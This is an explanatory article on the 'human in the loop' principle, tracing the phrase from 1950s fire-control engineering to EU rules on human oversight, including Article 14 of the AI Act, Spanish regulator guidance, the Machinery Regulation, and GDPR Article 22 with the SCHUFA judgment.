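# The "human in the loop" principle in AI and robotics regulation: meaningful human control and the responsibility of designers

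## Where the phrase comes from and what it covers

"Human in the loop" describes arrangements in which a person can intervene in an automated system's decisions. Engineers working on weapons controls used the phrase in the 1950s. Lawmakers, regulators and companies now use it far more loosely, for almost any requirement that a person supervise an AI system or a robot, approve what it proposes or be able to stop it. The usual legal term is human oversight, which means that people supervise a system while it is in use.

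The requirement has wide support and many critics. Some doubt that a human supervisor can notice a machine's mistakes in time. Others object that rules about the supervisor leave out the people who designed, trained and maintained the machine and so determined much of its behaviour beforehand. Both disputes depend on what the loop is and where the person stands in it.

### The control loop

A control loop keeps some quantity near a target. In a heated room, a thermometer (the sensor) measures the temperature. A thermostat (the controller) compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen and switches on the boiler (the actuator) if the room is too cold. The boiler warms the room, the thermometer registers the change, and the thermostat responds to the new reading. This return of the effect to the sensor is called feedback, and it makes the arrangement a loop. A boiler on a simple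 timer has no feedback and keeps heating a room that is already hot. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a fixed altitude works like the thermostat, with an altimeter as the sensor, a flight computer as the controller and the movable surfaces on the tail as the actuator.

A person can have two different roles in such a loop. A pilot who flies by hand reads the altimeter, moves the stick and so serves as the loop's controller, one component among others. With the autopilot on, the same pilot is an overseer who chooses the altitude, watches the instruments and takes over if something looks wrong. People have used "in the loop" for both roles almost from the start, and this caused much of the later confusion.

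### From gunnery to machine learning

Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced the phrase by searching the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand. They suspect that engineers were saying it, or something close to it, in the 1940s. Their dates are the earliest they could find, so older printed uses may exist.

Early uses of the phrase come from military control systems, especially missile fire control, where the problem was precision. An operator adapts to whatever controls he is given. This helps the designer, because a person can get tolerable results from poor equipment, but it also means that an equation describing the operator with one set of controls fails with another. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, concluded that the designer should build the machinery so that the person's task is "no more complex than that of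 a simple amplifier", because operators respond more precisely and less variably when their task is simple, at least over short periods.

An amplifier turns an input into a proportionally larger output. An operator acting as one would only have to move the handle in proportion to the error on the display, twice as far for twice the error. Steering a sluggish machine is harder, because the operator must also judge how fast the error is growing and how long the last correction will take to work. Birmingham and Taylor, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, wanted the equipment to take over as much of this extra work as possible, and called the method "unburdening". On Anderson and Fort's reading, Birmingham thought that mechanical parts should replace people altogether wherever feasible. He accepted that some systems need a person to monitor them for safety, but treated that as separate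 from the person's work as a component.

Anderson and Fort's earliest printed example of the exact phrase comes from a 1958 progress report by the same laboratory, in a passage on target tracking. In 1963 Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, listed "man out of the loop" among the catch phrases of his field. He thought the question was often semantic and preferred his own slogan, "man optimized in the system".

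The phrase then took on other meanings. In 1988 an author used "human in the loop" for simulations in which people act in real time, and by 1995 it could describe a military simulator that trains the person using it. In machine learning, from about 1993, the human in the loop was instead someone who taught an algorithm. Other authors in the 1990s used the phrase to mean only that a person was involved in some way.

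"Human on the loop" has an equally odd history. Anderson and Fort's earliest example, from 2000, concerns a virtual museum where visitors feel the exhibits through touch devices, and has nothing to do with supervision. In 2011 the phrase described people who monitored the planning of drone missions, and in 2012 it described people who actively guided such planning. None of the authors Anderson and Fort cite settled the vocabulary. Anderson and Fort see a contradiction in what AI ethics inherited from engineers, who had measured people by how easily a system could do without them. They use this contradiction to argue that people belong inside the communities that make a technology.

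### The definitions of 2019

The terms European officials now use come from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission convened. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018 and delivered a revised text in March 2019 after a consultation, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group listed "human agency and oversight" as one of seven requirements and named three approaches to oversight.

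Under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*, the group defined human in the loop as people being able to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, but added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". Human on the loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it runs. Human in command, the broadest of the three, means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. To mean much, the power to decide how to use a system must include the power to decide not to use it.

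If a benefits office buys a system to score each claim for the likelihood of fraud, the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The office, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer. Anyone who supervises the system day to day is an operator, and an operator assigned to check individual cases is a reviewer.

With a human in the loop, the system can recommend stopping a payment, but the payment continues until a caseworker has opened the file and agreed. With a human on the loop, the system stops payments by itself, while a supervisor monitors the figures and steps in when, say, the number of stopped payments in one district triples overnight. With a human in command, the head of the office can decide to use the scores only to pick files for a closer look, or to drop the system because it harms people it should help. The three can exist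 side by side, but an office may have a caseworker on every file and still have nobody with the authority to ask whether it should be scoring claimants at all.

Current usage stays close to these definitions. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), uses "human in the loop" to mean that the AI suggests and a person validates or corrects before anything happens. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes people on the loop as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. This description leaves out the design stage, which the Expert Group had included in "on the loop". In the benefits office, that stage would have included choosing which past cases to train the system on and how high a score must be before a payment stops.

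Other definitions are so wide that they exclude very little. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute apply the term to any process or design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration "at strategic points". In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price define it more narrowly, as an individual who takes part in a single, particular decision together with an algorithm, because they think this is the meaning regulators have in mind. Their definition deliberately does not require the individual to achieve anything, so it includes a caseworker who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day.

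They also point out that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. An elevator has had no human in the loop since the elevator operators left if its task is to travel to the requested floor, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, with the fraud score, a caseworker who decides whether to stop a payment is in the loop of that decision but outside the loop that selected her forty files from ten thousand claims.

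A person's mere presence is easy to arrange, so regulators have begun to specify that oversight should be "meaningful" or "effective". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight "meaningful" when a person is actively involved and improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than performing a formality, and "effective" when the involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The related phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It means control of a kind sufficient for people to direct what a system does and rightly answer for it, though what suffices is disputed.

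### A loop with no way back

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the word "loop" itself. They refer to an early diagram of a remotely supervised robot, in which sensors send readings to a controller and the controller sends commands back to the actuators. An engineer can extend this circuit to include a person at a control desk. That person is literally in a loop, because the robot's next readings show what the last command did.

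They argue that most systems that sort, score or recommend have no such circuit. Information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, but nobody routinely expects the outcome to be reported back to those sources. In the benefits office, the score draws on tax records, an address register and earlier claims. The caseworker stops a payment and opens the next file. If the claimant then falls behind with the rent, the caseworker may never find out and the system may never record it.

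Their second point is that the phrase has two everyday senses. Keeping someone "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what happens. When a company announces a human in the loop, listeners may suppose that the person controls the result when he or she only receives a copy of it. Wilson and colleagues call such talk "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The term means language that shows a system in the best possible light and leaves out its drawbacks.

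They accept one real loop, in systems that learn interactively. A person corrects the output, the correction goes into further training, and the next output differs. But that loop is meant to improve the model, and it does not by itself give anyone oversight of the decisions a finished model makes about people.

Many offices have no analogue of the robot's loop, but Wilson and colleagues go too far when they write that decision systems have none. A benefits office could send the result of every appeal back to the caseworker and the provider, and could measure each month how many stopped payments turned out to be lawful claims. This feedback would be slower and less complete than a robot's sensor data, and somebody would have to build the system and pay for it. Leaving it out is usually a design choice. A reviewer can prevent a particular harm without such feedback if she has enough evidence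 about the case and the authority to say no, but she cannot find out over time whether she is good at the job.

### Why rule-makers want a person there

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the human in the loop to do. They distinguish nine roles but do not consider the list complete. The examples below apply these roles to the benefits office.

| Role | What the person is there for | In the benefits office |
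|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, adjust for unusual circumstances or counter bias | A caseworker notices that the file combines two claimants with the same name |
| Resilience | To take over, or stop everything, when the system breaks down | Staff process claims by hand after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | A caseworker explains the refusal, so that the claimant can answer it |
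| Dignitary | To treat the person affected as more than a set of data | The claimant can speak to someone before losing an income |
| Accountability | To carry legal or moral responsibility | A named official signs each accusation of fraud |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risk | The office mentions its review team whenever a journalist calls |
| Friction | To slow the process down | No payment stops until someone has read the file |
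| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | A staff agreement keeps the caseworkers in their posts |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | A clerk types in the claimant's answers and puts the result into plain words |

One person often fills several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. A reviewer whose role is to slow decisions down deliberately makes the office less efficient. Keeping a job for its own sake protects the worker but may harm the people affected by the decisions. If a caseworker doesn't know how a score was produced, their explanation of it is a rationalisation, yet it may still make the decision easier to accept. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. If so, involving a human can make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not the human contributed anything to it.

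The accountability role is meant to address what philosophers and lawyers call the responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. The provider did not decide this case, the office relied on the provider, and the caseworker relied on the score. Requiring a signature guarantees that someone is named, but not that it is the right person. Crootof and colleagues think that a person in the loop may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They add that courts and companies can just as easily assign responsibility to somebody who has none of these.

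At least one set of figures supports the corrective role. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. Without any human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged those who did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

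The comparison favours human review, but it was not an experiment. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, which could explain part of the gap. Even with human review, the process wrongly accused people in more than four cases out of ten, which is weak support for the remedy that the state then adopted.

### The warning about adding strengths

Crootof and colleagues argue that many of these rules fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that a person plus a machine will have the strengths of both. The name comes from lists engineers used to draw up of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Machines are fast and consistent, while people understand context. But a combined system may just as well be slow because of the person and rigid because of the machine, and it brings new kinds of error that neither would produce alone.

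One of these is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Another is the loss of skill in people who seldom do the task themselves. Misleading displays can also cause what looks like plain human error. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff took steps that uncovered the reactor core because an instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the core.

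Crootof and colleagues accept that people and machines can work well together. They mention the chess teams of people and computers that for a time played better than either alone, and they cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as proof that lawmakers can handle mixed systems well. They object to rules that require a human in the loop and do nothing more. For example, a car's software may follow a motorway curve very well but be unable to deal with debris on the road. The obvious rule is to hand control to the driver when debris appears, but the handover can come too late. The US road safety regulator found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the first impact, so there was formally a human in the loop at the moment of each crash. Crootof and colleagues argue that a better rule would require the manufacturer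 to assume that the driver may be tired or distracted, to give a warning, and to leave the driver enough time to take in the situation before the car hands over control.

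## What ethical guidelines and safety law require

Rules on human oversight differ widely in what they require beyond having a person present. The best-known international principles leave nearly everything to whoever builds or uses the system. The European Union's AI Act lists what an operator must be able to do and makes the provider responsible for most of it. EU machinery law also limits the commands that a robot's supervisor can give.

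### International principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in 2019 and revised it in 2024. Governments that sign up to it make a political commitment that no court can enforce. The principles apply to "AI actors", meaning every organisation or individual with an active part in a system's life, from developer to operator. In 2019 the OECD asked these actors for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". In 2024 it changed this to a capacity for human agency and oversight, and added that the safeguards should also address misuse. In a separate principle on safety, the OECD calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way.

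A company could meet the OECD's safety principle with an on-call engineer who can switch a service off, if that suits the context, because the principle does not require anyone to watch the system constantly. The OECD does not specify who should be able to override a system or how quickly. It expects AI actors, including developers as well as the people on duty, to answer for the proper functioning of their systems according to their roles.

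UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is not binding either, but is more explicit about who oversees what. States should ensure that ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of a system's life cycle can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. UNESCO infers from this that human oversight includes both individual oversight and "inclusive public oversight". In the benefits office, a caseworker who checks a file provides individual oversight. Public oversight could come from an audit office that publishes the error rate, or from claimants' groups that the benefits office consults before it buys the system.

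UNESCO also accepts that people will sometimes hand over control because a machine does the job better. It insists that people make that choice themselves, in limited contexts, and that as a rule they do not leave life-and-death decisions to an AI system. Where an effect is irreversible or hard to reverse, a human should make the final decision. A stopped payment that makes someone lose their home might well qualify, but UNESCO does not specify how hard to reverse an effect must be.

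### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duty of human oversight applies to systems in the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which officials published for comment on 19 May, set out two routes into this class. A system belongs to it if it serves as a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that stops a lift when the cable wears thin is an example. A system also belongs to the class if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

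- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and democratic processes

The list includes decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits, so a fraud score that an office uses to stop payments would very probably be high-risk.

Under the European Commission's draft, the office's system can be high-risk even if it only advises and a caseworker makes every decision. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which adding a person does not change. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, give the example of software that reads job applicants' CVs and produces a "suitability" score, which can be high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final choice.

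This reading avoids the absurd result that a provider could, just by promising a human reviewer, take its system out of the high-risk class and escape the duty to equip reviewers properly.

Human work before and after a system runs can still help a provider to prove that a system on the list is exempt. A provider can claim the exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. For example, a program that polishes the wording of a caseworker's finished letter might qualify. The exemption is never available for profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, so it could not cover the fraud score. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing one system into several harmless-looking modules. The European Commission would assess the modules together if their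 joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and would treat AI agents that carry out linked actions in the same way.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) that the Commission had planned to publish them by 2 February 2026. The consultation closed in July, and according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November.

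### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14, the Act's central provision on oversight, has five paragraphs. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left these paragraphs unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text as at 27 July 2026.

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty therefore applies from the design stage. Article 16 assigns it to the provider, along with the other technical requirements for high-risk systems. The Act does not define "effectively". A provider might read it as requiring only that an operator can see and change the output, while a regulator might want proof that operators prevent harm.

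**Paragraph 2** says the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider might instruct caseworkers to treat a high fraud score as a reason to open the file, but could foresee that busy caseworkers may start to treat it as proof of fraud. The paragraph refers in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight therefore supplements sound design, and a provider cannot sell a carelessly designed model on the ground that a caseworker will correct its errors.

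Paragraph 3 makes the amount of oversight depend on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. There are two kinds of oversight measures, and a system may need both. The provider builds some into the system if technically feasible, for example by making the software hold a payment decision until a caseworker has opened the evidence. The deployer carries out others, such as a weekly check of a random sample of decisions. The provider must identify both kinds before putting the system on the market, though the deployer can add checks of its own.

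**Paragraph 4** lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and faults. A caseworker would need to know, for instance, that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved house.
- They must remain aware of automation bias.
- They must interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80 percent chance of fraud unless the developers have calibrated the scale that way.
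- They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene or halt the system with a stop button or something similar, in such a way that it comes to rest in a safe state.

The last of these applies to office software as well as to machines on a factory floor. If the stop button in the benefits office freezes every pending payment, thousands of people may go without money while engineers look for the fault. A safe state would probably continue existing payments and put new accusations on hold.

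The item on automation bias requires the provider to enable operators to stay aware of the tendency to over-trust a system's output, for example with warnings and training material. The paragraph does not require evidence that operators resist this tendency. A caseworker who knows that people over-trust scores can still approve a file without reading it after handling hundreds of others.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a station with a database of photographs. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because a second officer who sees that a colleague has confirmed the match is likely to agree. But EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for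 law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect. The other four paragraphs continue to apply.

Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. For all other high-risk systems, the article requires that people be able to oversee and override the system, but it does not specify whether they must approve each decision or step in only when something goes wrong. The Act therefore allows what the Commission's Expert Group calls a human on the loop, if that is proportionate to the risk.

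### What the deployer owes

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. The article otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise its staff.

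Authority is the easiest of these to neglect. The provider can add an "override" button, but whether caseworkers feel free to use it depends on their manager. An office that requires a written explanation for every rejected score but none for an accepted one discourages its staff from overriding the system.

The Omnibus relaxed a related duty in Article 4, which covers staff's general knowledge of AI. According to Legal 500, providers and deployers must now take measures to support this knowledge but need not guarantee a specific level. This does not lower the standard for operators of high-risk systems, because Article 26 separately requires them to be competent.

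| Matter | What the provider owes | What the deployer owes | Where in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight | A system, with an interface, that people can oversee effectively | No separate duty | Article 14(1) |
| Oversight measures | Identify them all; build in those that are feasible | Carry out those that the provider leaves to it | Article 14(3) |
| Understanding the system | Make its limits and outputs intelligible to operators | Train the operators | Articles 14(4) and 26 |
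| Automation bias | Enable operators to stay aware of it | Choose competent people and support them | Articles 14(4) and 26 |
| Overriding and stopping | Build the means to do both | Give operators the authority to use them | Articles 14(4) and 26 |
| Daily use | Supply instructions | Follow them, monitor the system, report risks and suspend use | Articles 13 and 26 |
| Remote biometric matches | Provide for double verification | Wait for two qualified people to confirm, unless an exception applies | Article 14(5) |

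Most of the legal duty therefore falls on the provider. The provider must identify beforehand even the measures that the deployer carries out, and Article 14 places no duty on the individual operator, who appears there only as someone to be equipped. At least on paper, this text does address designers, contrary to critics' complaint that oversight rules ignore them.

One weakness of this division is that a provider must plan oversight for workplaces it does not run. Whether a caseworker can read the evidence properly depends on whether she has ten files a day or two hundred, and the Act does not limit the number. The provider could set a limit in its instructions, which Article 26 would then oblige the office to follow. But a provider that wants to sell the system as a way to save on staff has little reason to set one.

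According to the European Commission, a deployer also becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the benefits office uses a general chatbot to rank claimants by likelihood of fraud, the office owes the design duties itself, even though it may know very little about how the chatbot works. The Omnibus partly solves this problem. According to Legal 500, the original provider must now give the new provider specified information, technical access and assistance, and a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

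### How a regulator would apply the article

Because Article 14 is general, regulators have started to explain what compliance might look like. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide that came out of a national trial in which companies tested the new rules with officials. The guide is not binding, and AESIA expects to update it for the Omnibus. It uses two invented examples, an insulin pump that calculates a patient's doses and a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive.

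AESIA goes further than the Act on the main choice. It would always have someone in command who takes ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions. For high-risk uses, it also usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, even when the volume is high. In its two cases, a doctor would validate or adjust each proposed insulin dose and an official would settle each family's amount. AESIA is wary of letting the system act and having a person reverse the action afterwards, because harm to someone's rights may be difficult to undo. This is a good reason in the case of a wrong insulin dose. However, AESIA admits that validating every action is often impossible at high volumes, and it does not explain how the doctor or official should keep up. Making a pump wait for a doctor before each dose may also endanger a patient who needs insulin at night.

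Under AESIA's scheme, the provider builds the technical means for setting the system's level of autonomy, and the deployer chooses the level for its own work. The system should record what it proposed or did and what the person finally decided. The benefits office could then use these records to calculate how often its caseworkers depart from the score. A rate close to zero would be a reason to check whether they read the files, though it could also mean that the score is excellent.

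AESIA's most practical idea is a test for automation bias. The provider can include a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The deployer uses it before launch and in later training to check whether staff notice the error, mark it and enter the right answer. The mode must run only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could harm someone. The Act requires awareness of automation bias only in vague terms, and this test gives deployers a way to measure it. The results will probably overstate how well staff catch errors, because people look harder for mistakes when they know they are in an exercise than at the end of an ordinary working day.

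AESIA is less clear about who is responsible for the outcome. At the start of the guide, it assigns final responsibility for a system's actions to people at both the provider and the organisation that uses the system. In its comments on automation bias, it assigns final responsibility to the people who interact with the system, since they evaluate the output and make the decision. The second statement may be meant to keep operators alert. Taken literally, it would remove the provider's share of responsibility once the caseworker makes a decision.

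### Dates and standards

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As Legal 500 points out, lawmakers chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the publication of technical standards, so companies should not expect another extension.

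A high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits office that starts using a fraud score in the autumn of 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the Act requires its provider to have designed it for human oversight.

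The delay has much to do with missing guidance. Duball reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they had neither guidelines nor standards to work from. Harmonised standards are detailed technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies can comply in other ways, but a provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

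The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026, on how providers should manage quality internally. The others were still in development, including prEN 18229-1, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight.

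The Commission has also promised guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements, as distinct from identifying high-risk systems. Without them, a provider designing an oversight screen has only the five paragraphs of the law and any suggestions from national regulators such as AESIA. Nobody has settled how much time a reviewer needs or what share of errors people must catch for oversight to count as effective.

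### Robots and other machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, contains much of the detail for robots. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can ensure all its essential safety functions in its working area without constant interaction with an operator. Driverless warehouse trucks and some farm vehicles fit this definition. Where relevant, these machines must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts and give a few commands.

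The regulation allows the supervisor only to start the machine, stop it, or bring it to a safe position and a safe state, and only while the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of present or imminent dangers. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

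This approach to oversight differs from that of Article 14. An operator under the AI Act has wide powers to disregard or reverse an output, but the Act cannot ensure that anyone is paying attention. The supervisor of a warehouse truck has very few powers, so a hasty remote command is less likely to cause an accident. The truck must also keep itself safe between alerts, so it does not depend on constant attention. The alerts remain a difficulty because the regulation does not set a minimum warning time, and a warning about an imminent collision may come too late for any human to respond, as it did in the Autopilot crashes.

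A machine that learns may not behave the same way a year after an inspector approved it. The regulation refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which would include a robot arm gradually finding quicker ways to move a part. The manufacturer must assess the hazards that could arise from the evolution it intends, and build the control system so that the arm never goes beyond its defined task and movement space, whatever it learns. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software makes safety-related decisions, the system must record data about them and keep it for a year so that authorities can check whether the machine conforms to the rules. If machine learning performs a safety function, an outside body must take part in the assessment.

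Limits on a robot arm's movement work without a supervisor. The manufacturer decides in advance how far the arm may reach, so no one has to notice in time that it has learned something dangerous. Such limits are much harder to write for a fraud-scoring system, which has no physical movement to restrict.

Until 2026, manufacturers of machinery with a high-risk AI component were set to have to comply with both this regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus changed that by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside their own safety law, while the requirements for products in Section B come mainly from sector law. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the recital explaining the move mentions possible overlaps between the two regulations. EUROGIP's *Machinery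 Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery and that, in principle, manufacturers need no separate assessment under the Act.

Lawmakers still intended protection of health and safety to remain equivalent, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), which described the agreed changes in May before their formal adoption. Manufacturers could also rely on standards written for the AI Act until standards for AI in machinery exist. Equivalence will be hard to judge for human oversight. The machinery rules specify more exactly what a supervisor sees and can do, but they contain no explicit counterpart to Article 14's requirement that operators stay aware of automation bias, and they cover health and safety rather than fundamental rights in general.

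A single workplace can therefore fall under both regimes. Machinery law governs human supervision of the driverless trucks in a warehouse. If the same company uses software to give its most punctual workers the best shifts, Article 14 will govern human supervision of that software. Simon and colleagues take this example of a high-risk use from the Commission's draft.

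## When a human reviewer changes which rules apply

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a fraud score stays in the high-risk class even if a caseworker makes every decision. By contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone. Adding a human reviewer may therefore take an organisation's decisions outside the article, and regulators and courts have had to work out which reviewers have that effect.

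### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody complains.

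Despite the prohibition, an organisation may let a machine decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. According to the preamble, such a law may cover the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, so the benefits office might be able to rely on one. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

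An organisation that uses an exception must still give the person safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the system's logic and the consequences of its use.

Human review therefore matters at two points, as *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains for the British version of the GDPR. A review before the decision can stop Article 22 from applying at all, while a review afterwards is one of the safeguards the article guarantees. So if software alone stops a payment, the claimant can demand that a person look at the case, but the claimant has no such right under Article 22 if a caseworker has already considered the file properly. The rest of the GDPR still applies in that case, and national law may provide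 an appeal.

### Which reviewers count

The EU's data protection authorities, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, set out the basic test in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). They warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who sees only the score could not meet this last condition, because she has no other data to compare it with.

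In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, turned this test into a more detailed checklist:

- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to alter the outcome. A prison officer who handles a parole application cannot change the software's prediction that the prisoner will reoffend, or the decision that a judge bases on it, so the officer's involvement does not count.
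- **Training.** The reviewer must be able to judge the decision on its merits. Disputing an automated diagnosis takes a health professional from the relevant specialty.
- **Independence and diligence.** The reviewer must be free to disagree. An employer can undermine this by limiting how many decisions staff may dispute, or by making them suffer for it.
- **Means.** The reviewer needs the right information and tools, and a chance to step in before the decision takes effect. Time matters too. The AEPD calculates that someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each day would have to read 21 pages a minute.

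Nearly everything on this list concerns the conditions of the reviewer's work. A regulator can check most of it from job descriptions, staffing figures and computer logs, without proving that any particular decision was wrong. But a reviewer with ample time and authority could still follow the machine out of habit. The AEPD recognises this risk and recommends continuous checks on the review process, in some cases with more than one supervisor.

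The Working Party told organisations to record the degree of human involvement when they assess a system's data protection risks, so the first judgment is also left to the organisation, which benefits if its human review counts as meaningful. It can judge generously because the standard is still vague. The consultation paper *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

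### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a person's score by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will repay a loan about as reliably as the others. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong.

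SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If this was right, SCHUFA did not owe OQ an explanation of an automated decision, because it had not made one, and the lender could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

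A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be the automated decision. The judges checked three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", and they read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the score was a product of automated profiling. To assess the effect on the applicant, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" if the score was too low. They concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Otherwise, they warned, companies could get around Article 22 by treating the score as preparation for someone else's decision.

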